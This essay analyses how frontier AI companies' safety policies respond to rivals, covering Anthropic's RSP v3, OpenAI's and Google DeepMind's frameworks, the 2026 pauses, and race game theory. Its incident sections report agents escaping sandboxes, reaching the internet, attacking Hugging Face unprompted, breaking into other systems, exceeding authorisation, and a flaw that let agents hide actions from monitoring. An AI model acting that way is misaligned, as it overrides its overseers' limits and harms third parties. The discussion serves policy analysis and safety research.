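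The argument therefore works best for a company that is much safer than its rivals and whose research makes those rivals safer too. Anthropic may be such a company, but every developer has a motive to believe this about itself. A company that pauses training can still do safety research on its existing models. When Anthropic postponed training its next model in November 2026, it had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

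Anthropic has made weaker claims elsewhere. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, didn't think unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," according to PC Gamer. Dawn reports that in June 2026 the company said a pause by one laboratory "accomplishes much less" than a joint one, because it would change who was ahead without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. According to Fortune, it supported a pause only if several leading laboratories in more than one country stopped under the same conditions. But a pause that accomplishes less than a joint one may still accomplish something, and only the backfire claim makes a promise to pause alone look harmful.

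Another reason for the change has little to do with rivals. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because that could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. Two weeks before version 3.0 appeared, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. A company in that position has a reason to keep finding that its models fall short of the threshold. Dropping the pause removes that incentive, but so would letting an outside body decide whether a model has reached the threshold.

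### What Anthropic still promises

Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the industry. For AI that could dramatically speed up AI research, its own plans include ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work, and regular tests of its models' alignment. It also promises to publish reports on its progress, with outside review.

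Anthropic's recommendation for the industry at this level is much more demanding than its own plans. Under the recommendation, each developer should have a strong argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own, and that they would not make one significantly more likely even if used by a malicious employee or a team backed by a leading state. This sets a result to achieve, whereas Anthropic's plans are mostly a list of work to do. The company could finish everything on its list, still lack the argument, and carry on without breaking the policy.

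In some situations, Anthropic does promise to hold itself to the higher standard or to keep up with its competitors. Two of these promises apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model or is about to, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
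| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall safety, and delay as needed to do so |
| A competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The promise about a lead follows from Anthropic's reasoning. If its nearest rival is six months behind, Anthropic can spend several months on safety without letting anyone less careful overtake it. But the delay uses up the lead, and Anthropic is no longer obliged to wait once the lead is gone.

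The table leaves out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic gave this situation as its reason for changing the policy, and it is also where commercial pressure to continue would be strongest. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case, but says it would "strongly consider" a pause.

Uncertainty also makes delay less likely, because the promises take effect only when Anthropic has clear or strong evidence about its competitors. Suppose it has four safe competitors and an independent 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each. It would have strong evidence about all four only 41% of the time (0.8⁴), so the promise to match them would not apply the other 59% of the time.

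These promises may soon matter. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic declared it had met its threshold for automated research, based on what it expects from future models. The day before, it had said that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. In its filing, Anthropic did not identify the future models or say when it expected them, and it was still evaluating the implications.

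Part of the threshold is a doubling in the pace of AI progress. METR reviewed an unredacted version of an earlier Anthropic report and calculated from the company's figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. If it is this hard to tell whether Anthropic's own work has reached the threshold, it will be harder still for Anthropic to judge whether its competitors' unreleased models have.

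### How small each company's share can look

Anthropic may also use a marginal risk analysis to justify going ahead. This analysis compares the danger from its models with the danger other developers' models pose anyway. If Anthropic relies on one when the industry's total risk is high, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the analysis plays a major role in the decision, the report must be approved by both the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

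Such comparisons can make the same model look more acceptable as the world becomes more dangerous. In the five-developer example, a developer with a 10% risk adds about 6.6 percentage points, bringing the total to 41%. If the other four each carried a 50% risk, their combined risk would be 93.8%, and the same developer would add only 0.6 points.

If all five were very dangerous, each could truthfully report that its marginal contribution to the danger was small, just as each of Glover's bandits could say he had taken only one bean from each bowl.

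Anthropic's policy partly guards against this, because the company promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small. Readers could then see that the total risk was very high, but the policy sets no level at which Anthropic has to stop.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than its rival's.

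The clause relies on a qualified form of the futility claim. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards only where it judges that doing so would make little difference, so a rival's carelessness isn't enough by itself.

How often that is true depends on the danger. Suppose 100 people want an AI's help with a weapon, and a rival's model will help anyone who asks. If OpenAI's model refuses, 90 turn to the rival and 10 give up. Relaxing OpenAI's safeguards would raise the number who get help from 90 to 100. The safeguards would be futile only if all 100 were willing and able to switch.

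The futility claim is much weaker for loss of control. An OpenAI agent that escaped would add to the danger from a rival's escaped agent, so a rival's carelessness gives OpenAI no reason to watch its own agents less closely. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post criticizing the 2025 version, points out that only the cybersecurity thresholds trigger safeguards against misalignment. It concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", partly because the framework is vague about how much assurance a safeguard has to provide. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, was also among the framework's critics, according to Fortune.

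Constantin reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026), but OpenAI still used it to classify Astra in September. OpenAI's recent changes have mostly made its rules stricter. In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had paused training and held back a model when it needed more time to meet its own safety standards.

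### Google DeepMind's recommendations to the industry

Google DeepMind notes in its Frontier Safety Framework that some safeguards have much less social value unless other developers adopt them widely. This is the insufficiency claim, and it is plainly correct for many safeguards. Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind separates what it will do itself from what it recommends to the industry.

Some safeguards are nearly useless unless rivals adopt them too. If five companies hold equally dangerous models, a thief needs to steal only one and will probably try the company with the weakest security. Better security at the most secure company would then protect almost nobody until the others improved theirs. But a company that trains its own agent not to seek power removes one source of danger even if no other company does the same. A developer that cites low adoption as a reason to do less should therefore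 show that the safeguard depends on rivals in the way that security against theft does.

### When each company may follow the other down

Clauses about rivals become more dangerous when several companies have them. Suppose companies A and B both score 10 on an invented scale of safeguards, and each may relax its safeguards to the other's level.

1. B rushes a release and slips to 6.
2. A's policy now allows it to relax to 6, and it does.
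3. B corrects the fault that caused the slip, but its policy no longer requires it to return to 10, because A is at 6.
4. Either company slips to 4, and the other may follow.

Neither company chose to abandon its standards, and each can truthfully blame the other. Both also have a financial reason to keep their standards low. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs, and a company could save that money if it were allowed to stop monitoring when a rival lapsed.

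OpenAI's condition that it must remain more protective than its rival would prevent the worst of this decline. If both companies had that rule, A's safeguards could fall from 10 to 7 after B's slipped to 6, but B would then have to rise above 7 and could not use A's reduction to justify staying at 6. But the rule works only if both companies measure safeguards the same way. If A had better filters and B had better security, each could consider itself ahead and relax a little further.

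Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors can fail in a different way. If two companies each promised to be careful only if the other was, they could keep their promises by both being careful or both being careless. Once both were careless, their promises wouldn't require them to improve.

A minimum standard that doesn't depend on rivals would limit how far companies weaken their safeguards in response to each other. Anthropic promises to maintain some protections regardless of what others do, but these fall well short of what it recommends for the most capable models. It thinks the best way to achieve that higher standard is for third parties to oversee all the leading developers and decide whether their safety arguments are good enough.

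### Critics and the companies' replies

Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders believe Anthropic broke its commitments when it dropped the pause pledge. Some of them concluded that no laboratory's safety promises are worth anything. He asks, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" If one company's conduct influences the others, withdrawing a promise can make them less careful, just as a pause might. Anthropic's backfire argument leaves out this risk.

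Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* called Anthropic's June offer to stop if others did "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always refuse. In November, Anthropic postponed a training run without waiting for its rivals. That answered the complaint about rivals, but the same critic objected that nobody outside the company could check the original date or judge when the safety work was good enough.

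In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts part of this criticism. He writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and he proposes a law covering all the leading developers. But he considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes that developers can build it safely.

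In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone relevant. If rivals were the only obstacle, Amodei should say yes. His fear of authoritarian states would no longer apply, but his other two reasons for opposing a pause would, so "others will build it anyway" may explain only part of his opposition. Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. He does not make this promise depend on what rivals do, even though Anthropic's policy warns that stopping alone could make the world less safe.

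## Pauses and withheld releases: what rivals did next

Company policies on rivals rest on predictions of what other developers would do if one held back. AI companies have held back several times since 2019, and these cases give some evidence on whether one developer's caution changes what others do.

We can't observe what rivals would have done in 2019 or 2026 without the pause. A company that launches a model a week after a competitor stops training may have ignored the pause, rushed to exploit it, or launched a month later than it otherwise would have. How we interpret each case therefore depends on when rivals made their decisions and what else might explain them.

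### GPT-2 and its copies

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write several convincing paragraphs on almost any topic. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei, then at OpenAI, led the team that built it. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam, so at first it published only a small version with 124 million parameters. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November.

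OpenAI said in August that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. That month Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two computer science graduates from Brown University, published a copy of the largest version, which they had trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. They defended the release partly by saying their work was easy to repeat. OpenAI's caution had kept a model of that size from the public for about six months.

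Some people followed OpenAI's example. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June that he would publish his own version of the largest model, then changed his mind after discussing it with OpenAI staff and others. He didn't think the model was very dangerous, but he wanted to support developers who stop to consider the risks. OpenAI reported that the Allen Institute for AI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, adopted staged releases.

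Somebody did copy GPT-2, as some had expected, but OpenAI's caution influenced some others. A single publication was enough to give everyone the model, however many other groups held back. Today's most capable models are much harder to copy, because two graduates could not afford to train one. GPT-2 also turned out to be fairly harmless. OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, so the episode doesn't show whether Gokaslan and Cohen would have published a model they thought could kill people.

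### The chatbot that Anthropic kept back

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. It used the model for safety research instead of releasing it, reportedly because it feared that a release would set off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March.

At best, Anthropic's restraint postponed the race by a few months, and the company may have lost the chance to be first with a popular chatbot. Anthropic hadn't announced its decision, so OpenAI could hardly have followed its example. *The Atlantic* later reported that OpenAI's leaders hurried to release their chatbot partly because they had heard that Anthropic was working on one. If so, OpenAI was responding to what it believed Anthropic had built, and keeping Claude off the market did nothing to reduce OpenAI's reason to hurry.

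*What just happened?* speculates that the ChatGPT team expected somebody else to launch a chatbot first. If so, the team misjudged Anthropic, which could have launched one but was not moving to do so at the time.

### August to November 2026

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills, although nobody had asked them to. Over the next few months OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some work. Both also released new models, as did their rivals.

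| Date in 2026 | Held back or restarted | Released or announced |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI says it has paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks | – |
| 31 August | Anthropic says it has paused its riskier training environments and halted external cyber evaluations | – |
| 3 September | – | OpenAI begins to release GPT-6 Astra |
| 22 September | – | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 |
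| By 25 September | OpenAI pauses training and testing of its most capable models | – |
| 28 September | News breaks that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI goes ahead with GPT-6.1 Sol |
| 30 September | – | Google announces Gemini 4 Argon, with restricted access |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training | – |
| 9 November | – | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| 30 November | Anthropic says it has delayed its next training run by at least six weeks | – |

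Elon Musk's company xAI also released Grok 4.7 during OpenAI's autumn pauses.

OpenAI had reason to stop because of problems with its own models, whether or not it wanted to set an example. Heath reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that the August pause came after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The September pause came after another model used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. Anthropic had found its own agents breaking into other organisations' systems, so its August pause may have been a response to those problems rather than to OpenAI's announcement two weeks earlier.

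Both companies also kept much of their business going. OpenAI's August pause covered only reinforcement learning that prepared models for release, and GPT-6 Astra went on sale about two weeks later. Anthropic stopped only its higher-risk training environments. A rival could have copied either company by pausing a small part of its work, and still launched a model the same month.

The launches are weak evidence that rivals ignored these pauses. Opus 5.5 was released two days after the incident that led to OpenAI's September pause, and Anthropic must by then have nearly finished the model. Any influence on rivals would be easier to see in models they began training after the pauses, which take months to be released.

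Even a launch with restrictions is hard to interpret. Google may have limited access to Argon because of OpenAI's troubles, because it was short of computing power, or because it had always planned to. These motives are easy to confuse. For example, Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan in September. It did this to save computing power for existing customers, in the same weeks that its leaders were discussing a safety pause.

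### Replies to Amodei's proposal

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities. He worried that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers).

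Amodei thought a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about how agents go wrong. Today's models can, and he believed that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
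2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. But evaluators slow a company down only if it acts on what they find, and Amodei put limits on the pace of development in the second and third steps. Employees of AI companies made a similar appeal in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked governments to help set the pace of development.

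Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly agreed and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. This is the clearest case of one developer influencing another, because Altman committed to a specific measure that Anthropic had just adopted. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic made OpenAI more willing to slow down. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that on 9 September the company was already looking for someone to slow the race. Siddiqui reports that, at a staff meeting before Amodei's essay appeared, Altman had also raised the idea of a pause coordinated with rivals.

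Musk wrote "Dario is right." According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could choose not to release what they developed to the public. *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* concludes that neither he nor Altman had endorsed the whole plan. Withholding releases would reduce misuse by customers but do little about an agent that escapes from a laboratory during training, the kind of accident that had just happened.

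Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested on 15 September that the industry didn't need to slow down together, citing as evidence Meta's delay of one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. A developer can therefore slow down without being influenced by its rivals, and counting such delays as imitation will overestimate how much the companies affect each other.

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported Amodei, while President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins." Trump's refusal mattered because the second step needed government support. In China, the state newspaper *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. It had some reason to think so, since according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei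 wanted to combine the slowdown with restrictions on chip sales to China so that China couldn't overtake the United States.

American rivals also had grounds for suspicion. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. If every company slows equally, the leader stays ahead, so a company in second place might refuse even if it took the danger seriously. Karpf wants regulation to set the pace because he doesn't think the companies should police themselves.

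On 29 September Trump and six companies, including Google, Meta and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic had adopted this idea alone 17 days earlier, and now it was, at least loosely, the stated policy of its main American rivals. But the accord is voluntary, and a company can work with an auditor without letting the auditor see very much.

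### Evaluators at work

Anthropic kept its promise about a month after making it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR staff received company computers, office space and access to internal tools. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, though the company may remove certain information, such as customers' data.

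METR had more freedom than any other evaluator. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes three levels of access. At the lowest, SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, needs Anthropic's permission to publish its results. A rival could therefore offer only the lowest level and still announce that it had admitted outside evaluators.

METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." Amodei had proposed evaluators partly so that companies could verify each other's restraint, but their rivalry also gives each company a reason to hide the details. Zvi praises both Anthropic and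 OpenAI for letting evaluators in, but thinks neither has delivered the full access it promised.

OpenAI is harder to assess. When Anthropic's METR team started work in October, UA.News reported only that OpenAI had promised a similar approach. A week later METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, published a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the reviewers found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

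The review was useful, but it was a pilot, and Altman had promised to match a permanent presence. It may also have come before his promise, since METR and Redwood had carried it out earlier in the year.

### Eleven days in September

OpenAI used its September pause to test its defences by having teams of agents try to break out of their closed environments. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. After making repairs, the company restarted reinforcement learning on 1 October, 11 days after it stopped, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

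Some of this work helped other companies whether or not they approved of the pause. One of the flaws, in the widely used data compression tool Brotli, could have let attackers run their own programs on other people's systems. Brotli's developers issued updated versions after OpenAI reported it. *Securing our frontier model training environment* also describes how OpenAI now keeps agents offline during training, a practice rivals can copy.

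An 11-day pause is a poor test of whether rivals will wait, because companies usually plan training runs months ahead. By the time a rival's managers had heard about the pause and discussed it, OpenAI would have restarted. On 30 November OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that it had paused "at a real competitive cost" and without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards, but it did not quantify that cost.

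To make such comparisons easier, OpenAI began publishing the perplexity of its models over time. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(average of −log(probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next))

A model's perplexity is 4 if it always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in four, and 2 if it always gives it one in two. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ and proposes to use it, with other tests, to set thresholds that no company may pass without adequate safeguards. If rivals tested on the same text, which is necessary for comparison, and published their figures, each could see whether the others were still advancing during a slowdown. But the figures would not measure how safely a company was working.

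### Anthropic's delay

On the same day, Amodei revealed that Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei said no security incident had caused the delay and Anthropic would extend it if necessary. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse.

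Anthropic's six-week delay is a better test than OpenAI's pauses, because it was longer and Anthropic chose it in advance. Amodei called six weeks very substantial, since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were 13 weeks ahead of its nearest rival and the rival didn't slow down, the delay would cut the lead to seven weeks. The actual loss should be smaller, because Anthropic is continuing its small-scale research, which UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports will make up for some of the lost time.

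Tech Trenches quotes a post in which Amodei said Anthropic had previously held back its Mythos model, from February to June 2026, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." If he was right, at least one rival kept advancing while Anthropic waited. That fits the premise that others won't stop, although for part of that time they may not have known that Anthropic was holding back a model.

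Anthropic mentioned the November delay on 26 October in its stock market listing documents, so rivals could have known about it a month before Amodei's essay. They have shown little sign of following. OpenAI called for shared limits on superintelligence but announced no new pause. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google had probably planned these before it heard about the delay, so they don't show that it sped up to take advantage. None of the companies appears to have said it slowed down because a rival did.

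Investors didn't punish Anthropic either. Its shares rose on the day of the essay, though Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that afternoon, so the essay's effect on the price can't be known. A lasting fall in the share price or a loss of customers would be better evidence that restraint costs a company money, but either would take months to appear.

Anthropic's conduct suggests that it would wait longer if its rivals had to as well. After training a model that advances the frontier, it now waits 14 days before using that model for research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long. He describes the 14 days as an experiment, so the gap may partly reflect caution about an untested rule. But we would also expect the gap if Anthropic thinks a long wait is worthwhile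 only when its rivals wait too. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Democratic victories in the November elections have made such a law more likely.

### Bengio's appeal to employees

On 8 October Bengio published an open letter, *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026), to researchers he had trained or who had built on his work. He argued that safety teams were not slowing the race enough, and that their work sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He asked the researchers to help organisations like LawZero instead.

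In the letter, Bengio rejects two versions of the race argument. One is that the United States must automate AI research before China does. The other is that each American company must do so before its competitors, because it alone would use the technology morally. Bengio replies that neither country nor any of the companies is prepared to build AI safely.

Bengio's reply addresses whether a careful developer would be less likely than its rivals to lose control of AI, which the race argument depends on. Suppose each of two rivals has a 20% chance of losing control of the first superintelligence, and whoever builds it first ends the race. The chance of disaster is 20% whichever of them wins, so hurrying to be first doesn't reduce it. If one developer could bring its own risk down to 5%, it would matter a great deal who won, and Amodei believes that AI can be built safely. He and Bengio therefore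 disagree about what a careful developer can do, as well as about what its rivals will do. But even if both rivals were equally likely to lose control, a government might still care which country would rule the world if neither lost it.

Bengio notes that Altman told the UN Security Council "We have a choice in front of us", but thinks the leading companies' executives don't act as if they believe it. In an earlier post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he said that agents misbehave because of the path the companies have chosen for AI, and that better governance and a different training method could correct this. Yet the letter also gives a historical example that supports the objection. In 1946 the United States offered to place atomic weapons under international control. The plan failed within a year because, in Bengio's account, neither side would leave the race first.

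He also quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September. Coxon told TIME that colleagues had accepted that the race was happening and thought it best to "put their head down, try and make their own work as safely as possible". Coxon called this a kind of fatalism. This attitude resembles the insufficiency claim, but without the hope of influencing anyone else. It can be partly self-fulfilling, because if everyone at each of five companies assumes that the other four won't change, nobody will propose the agreement that might have changed them.

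Bengio concedes there are reasons to stay, above all that employees have far more information and resources than the public. Employees may also influence other companies indirectly. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. This is his account of his own company's influence. Zvi likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

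In the five-developer example, suppose one company's safety staff resign and its risk rises from 10% to 12%. The total risk would go from 41% to about 42%. Their work elsewhere could offset this by lowering the risk at each of the five companies by only about 0.4 percentage points. But all five would have to use that work, and LawZero has yet to name a developer that uses scientist AI.

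## How one developer's work can change what others choose

Leaving a company to do safety work elsewhere helps only if the remaining developers have a reason to use that work. Game theory is one way to study such reasons, by working out what each participant would choose given what the others are likely to do.

### A race to build the first AI

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI:

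1. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum.
2. It chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
3. Its score is its capability minus its safety level. The highest score wins and ends the race.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

Suppose one team has a capability of 1.2, its rival has 0.9, and both choose a safety level of 0.3. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so the stronger team wins by 0.9 to 0.6, with a 70% chance of disaster. If it raises its safety level to 0.5, it still wins by 0.7 to 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 50%. But at a safety level of 0.7, its score drops to 0.5, its rival wins, and the chance of disaster is 70% again.

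The leader's caution therefore helps until it uses up the lead, and then achieves nothing. The futility claim holds from that point because only the winner can cause a disaster here. In the five-developer example, any developer can cause one, so a careful company lowers the total risk even if it comes second.

How much safety the teams choose depends partly on their enmity, or how much each team minds losing to another. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team therefore thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

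Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing its own choice alone. If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, a team that cuts its safety level slightly gains a better chance of winning but makes its own victory more dangerous. These effects balance when

safety level = maximum capability ÷ (enmity × number of teams)

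or at total safety if the formula gives more than 1. With a maximum capability of 2, an enmity of 1 and five teams, each team chooses 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. The paper's formulas give these chances when the maximum capability is 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
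| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always reduces the danger. Adding teams usually increases it, but can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 6, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 2% to 0.5%.

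The danger is lowest when nobody knows any team's capability. A leader who knows that a rival is close behind has to cut corners to stay ahead, whereas one who knows it has a large lead can be careful. It is less clear whether private or public information is safer. Public information can be safer when enmity is low and capability matters little, and in a related model of military races it usually is, unless a small lead almost guarantees victory.

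### A game with two developers

A simpler game with invented numbers shows what would have to change before a rival chose safety. Two developers each start with 5 points and choose to be safe or fast. A fast developer takes 3 points' worth of customers and influence from a safe rival. Each fast developer also creates a 10% chance of a catastrophe in which both developers would lose 20 points, which lowers each developer's expected score by 2.

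If both are safe, each keeps 5. If both are fast, each has 5 − 2 − 2 = 1. If only one is fast, it gets 5 + 3 − 2 = 6 and its safe rival gets 5 − 3 − 2 = 0. A developer does better by being fast whether its rival is safe (6 instead of 5) or fast (1 instead of 0). The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both choose fast and end up with 1, though both would prefer 5.

In this game, others will go ahead whatever the careful developer does, as the objection assumes. Even so, a developer that is the only one to choose safety halves the expected harm to each side, from 4 to 2, though its own payoff falls from 1 to 0.

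The rival gains 3 by being fast, either by taking customers or by not losing them, but suffers 2 in expected harm. It will therefore choose to be fast unless something makes the gain smaller than the expected harm.

| Change to the game | Both safe | Both fast | One fast, one safe | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 each | 1 each | 6 and 0 | Fast |
| Advantage of speed falls to 1.5 | 5 each | 1 each | 4.5 and 1.5 | Safe |
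| Fast developers pay a fine of 1.5 | 5 each | −0.5 each | 4.5 and 0 | Safe |
| Both believe the chance of catastrophe is 20% | 5 each | −3 each | 4 and −2 | Safe |
| Advantage is 1.5 and a catastrophe does half the harm | 5 each | 3 each | 5.5 and 2.5 | Fast |

A verified conditional commitment doesn't change any of the original payoffs. If each developer will be safe only when it can confirm that the other is, neither can get 6 by exploiting the other, so they have to choose between 5 each if both are safe and 1 each if neither is.

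### Cheaper safe designs

Being faster is less of an advantage when a safe product does more of what customers want. With RLHF, customers even preferred the safer model. Scientist AI is at a greater disadvantage as long as its buyers have to do without an agent, so Bengio's claim that he can build an honest agent matters a great deal.

An improvement may have no visible effect on rivals until it is large enough. If better safe designs cut the advantage from 3 to 2.2, both developers still choose fast, but if a further cut brings it to 1.9, both switch. The absence of adopters so far is therefore weak evidence that scientist AI could never influence the industry, and no evidence that it is close to doing so.

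Governments could also pay careful developers to keep up with their competitors. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that such subsidies don't reliably make a race safer unless the careful developers are much more careful than their competitors. Otherwise the government may just be funding a developer that is only slightly more careful than the others.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) tries to separate the reward for being first from the fact that each company bears only part of the harm it causes. Gan models three companies going from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the companies race, they take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, they take 69 months, with a 4.1% chance. These figures come from an illustrative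 scenario, not a forecast.

The competition to be first accounts for about 65% of the difference in risk. That share would fall to about 44% if racing at full speed carried a 25% chance of catastrophe. Both figures are averages, because the share depends on which of the two causes one removes first. Cheaper safe designs and other ways of reducing the prize could therefore reduce the risk a lot, but laws that make companies pay for harm would still have to address much of the problem.

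Gan also finds that companies would slow to the coordinated pace if each published its capability research immediately. None could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own discoveries. He notes that real releases are late and incomplete. His model covers the risk from misaligned AI, not from terrorists who download a model, so it doesn't address the worry about open-weight models.

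### Liability and audits

A fast developer in the game considers its own expected loss of 2 but ignores its rival's loss of 2. If a court could make it pay for both, it would lose 4 by being fast and gain only 3, so it would choose safety.

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes this kind of liability for AI that is highly capable, general and autonomous. Victims would not have to prove negligence (strict liability), and they could claim the full damages from any one of the companies responsible (joint and several liability). American law already imposes strict liability on people who transport explosives or poisons.

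Liability works poorly for the largest disasters. A company with $1 trillion can't pay $10 trillion in damages, and nobody could sue after human extinction. Aguirre would therefore let judges halt dangerous projects before they cause harm, and would hold executives personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. An executive may fear prison more than a fine that shareholders would pay.

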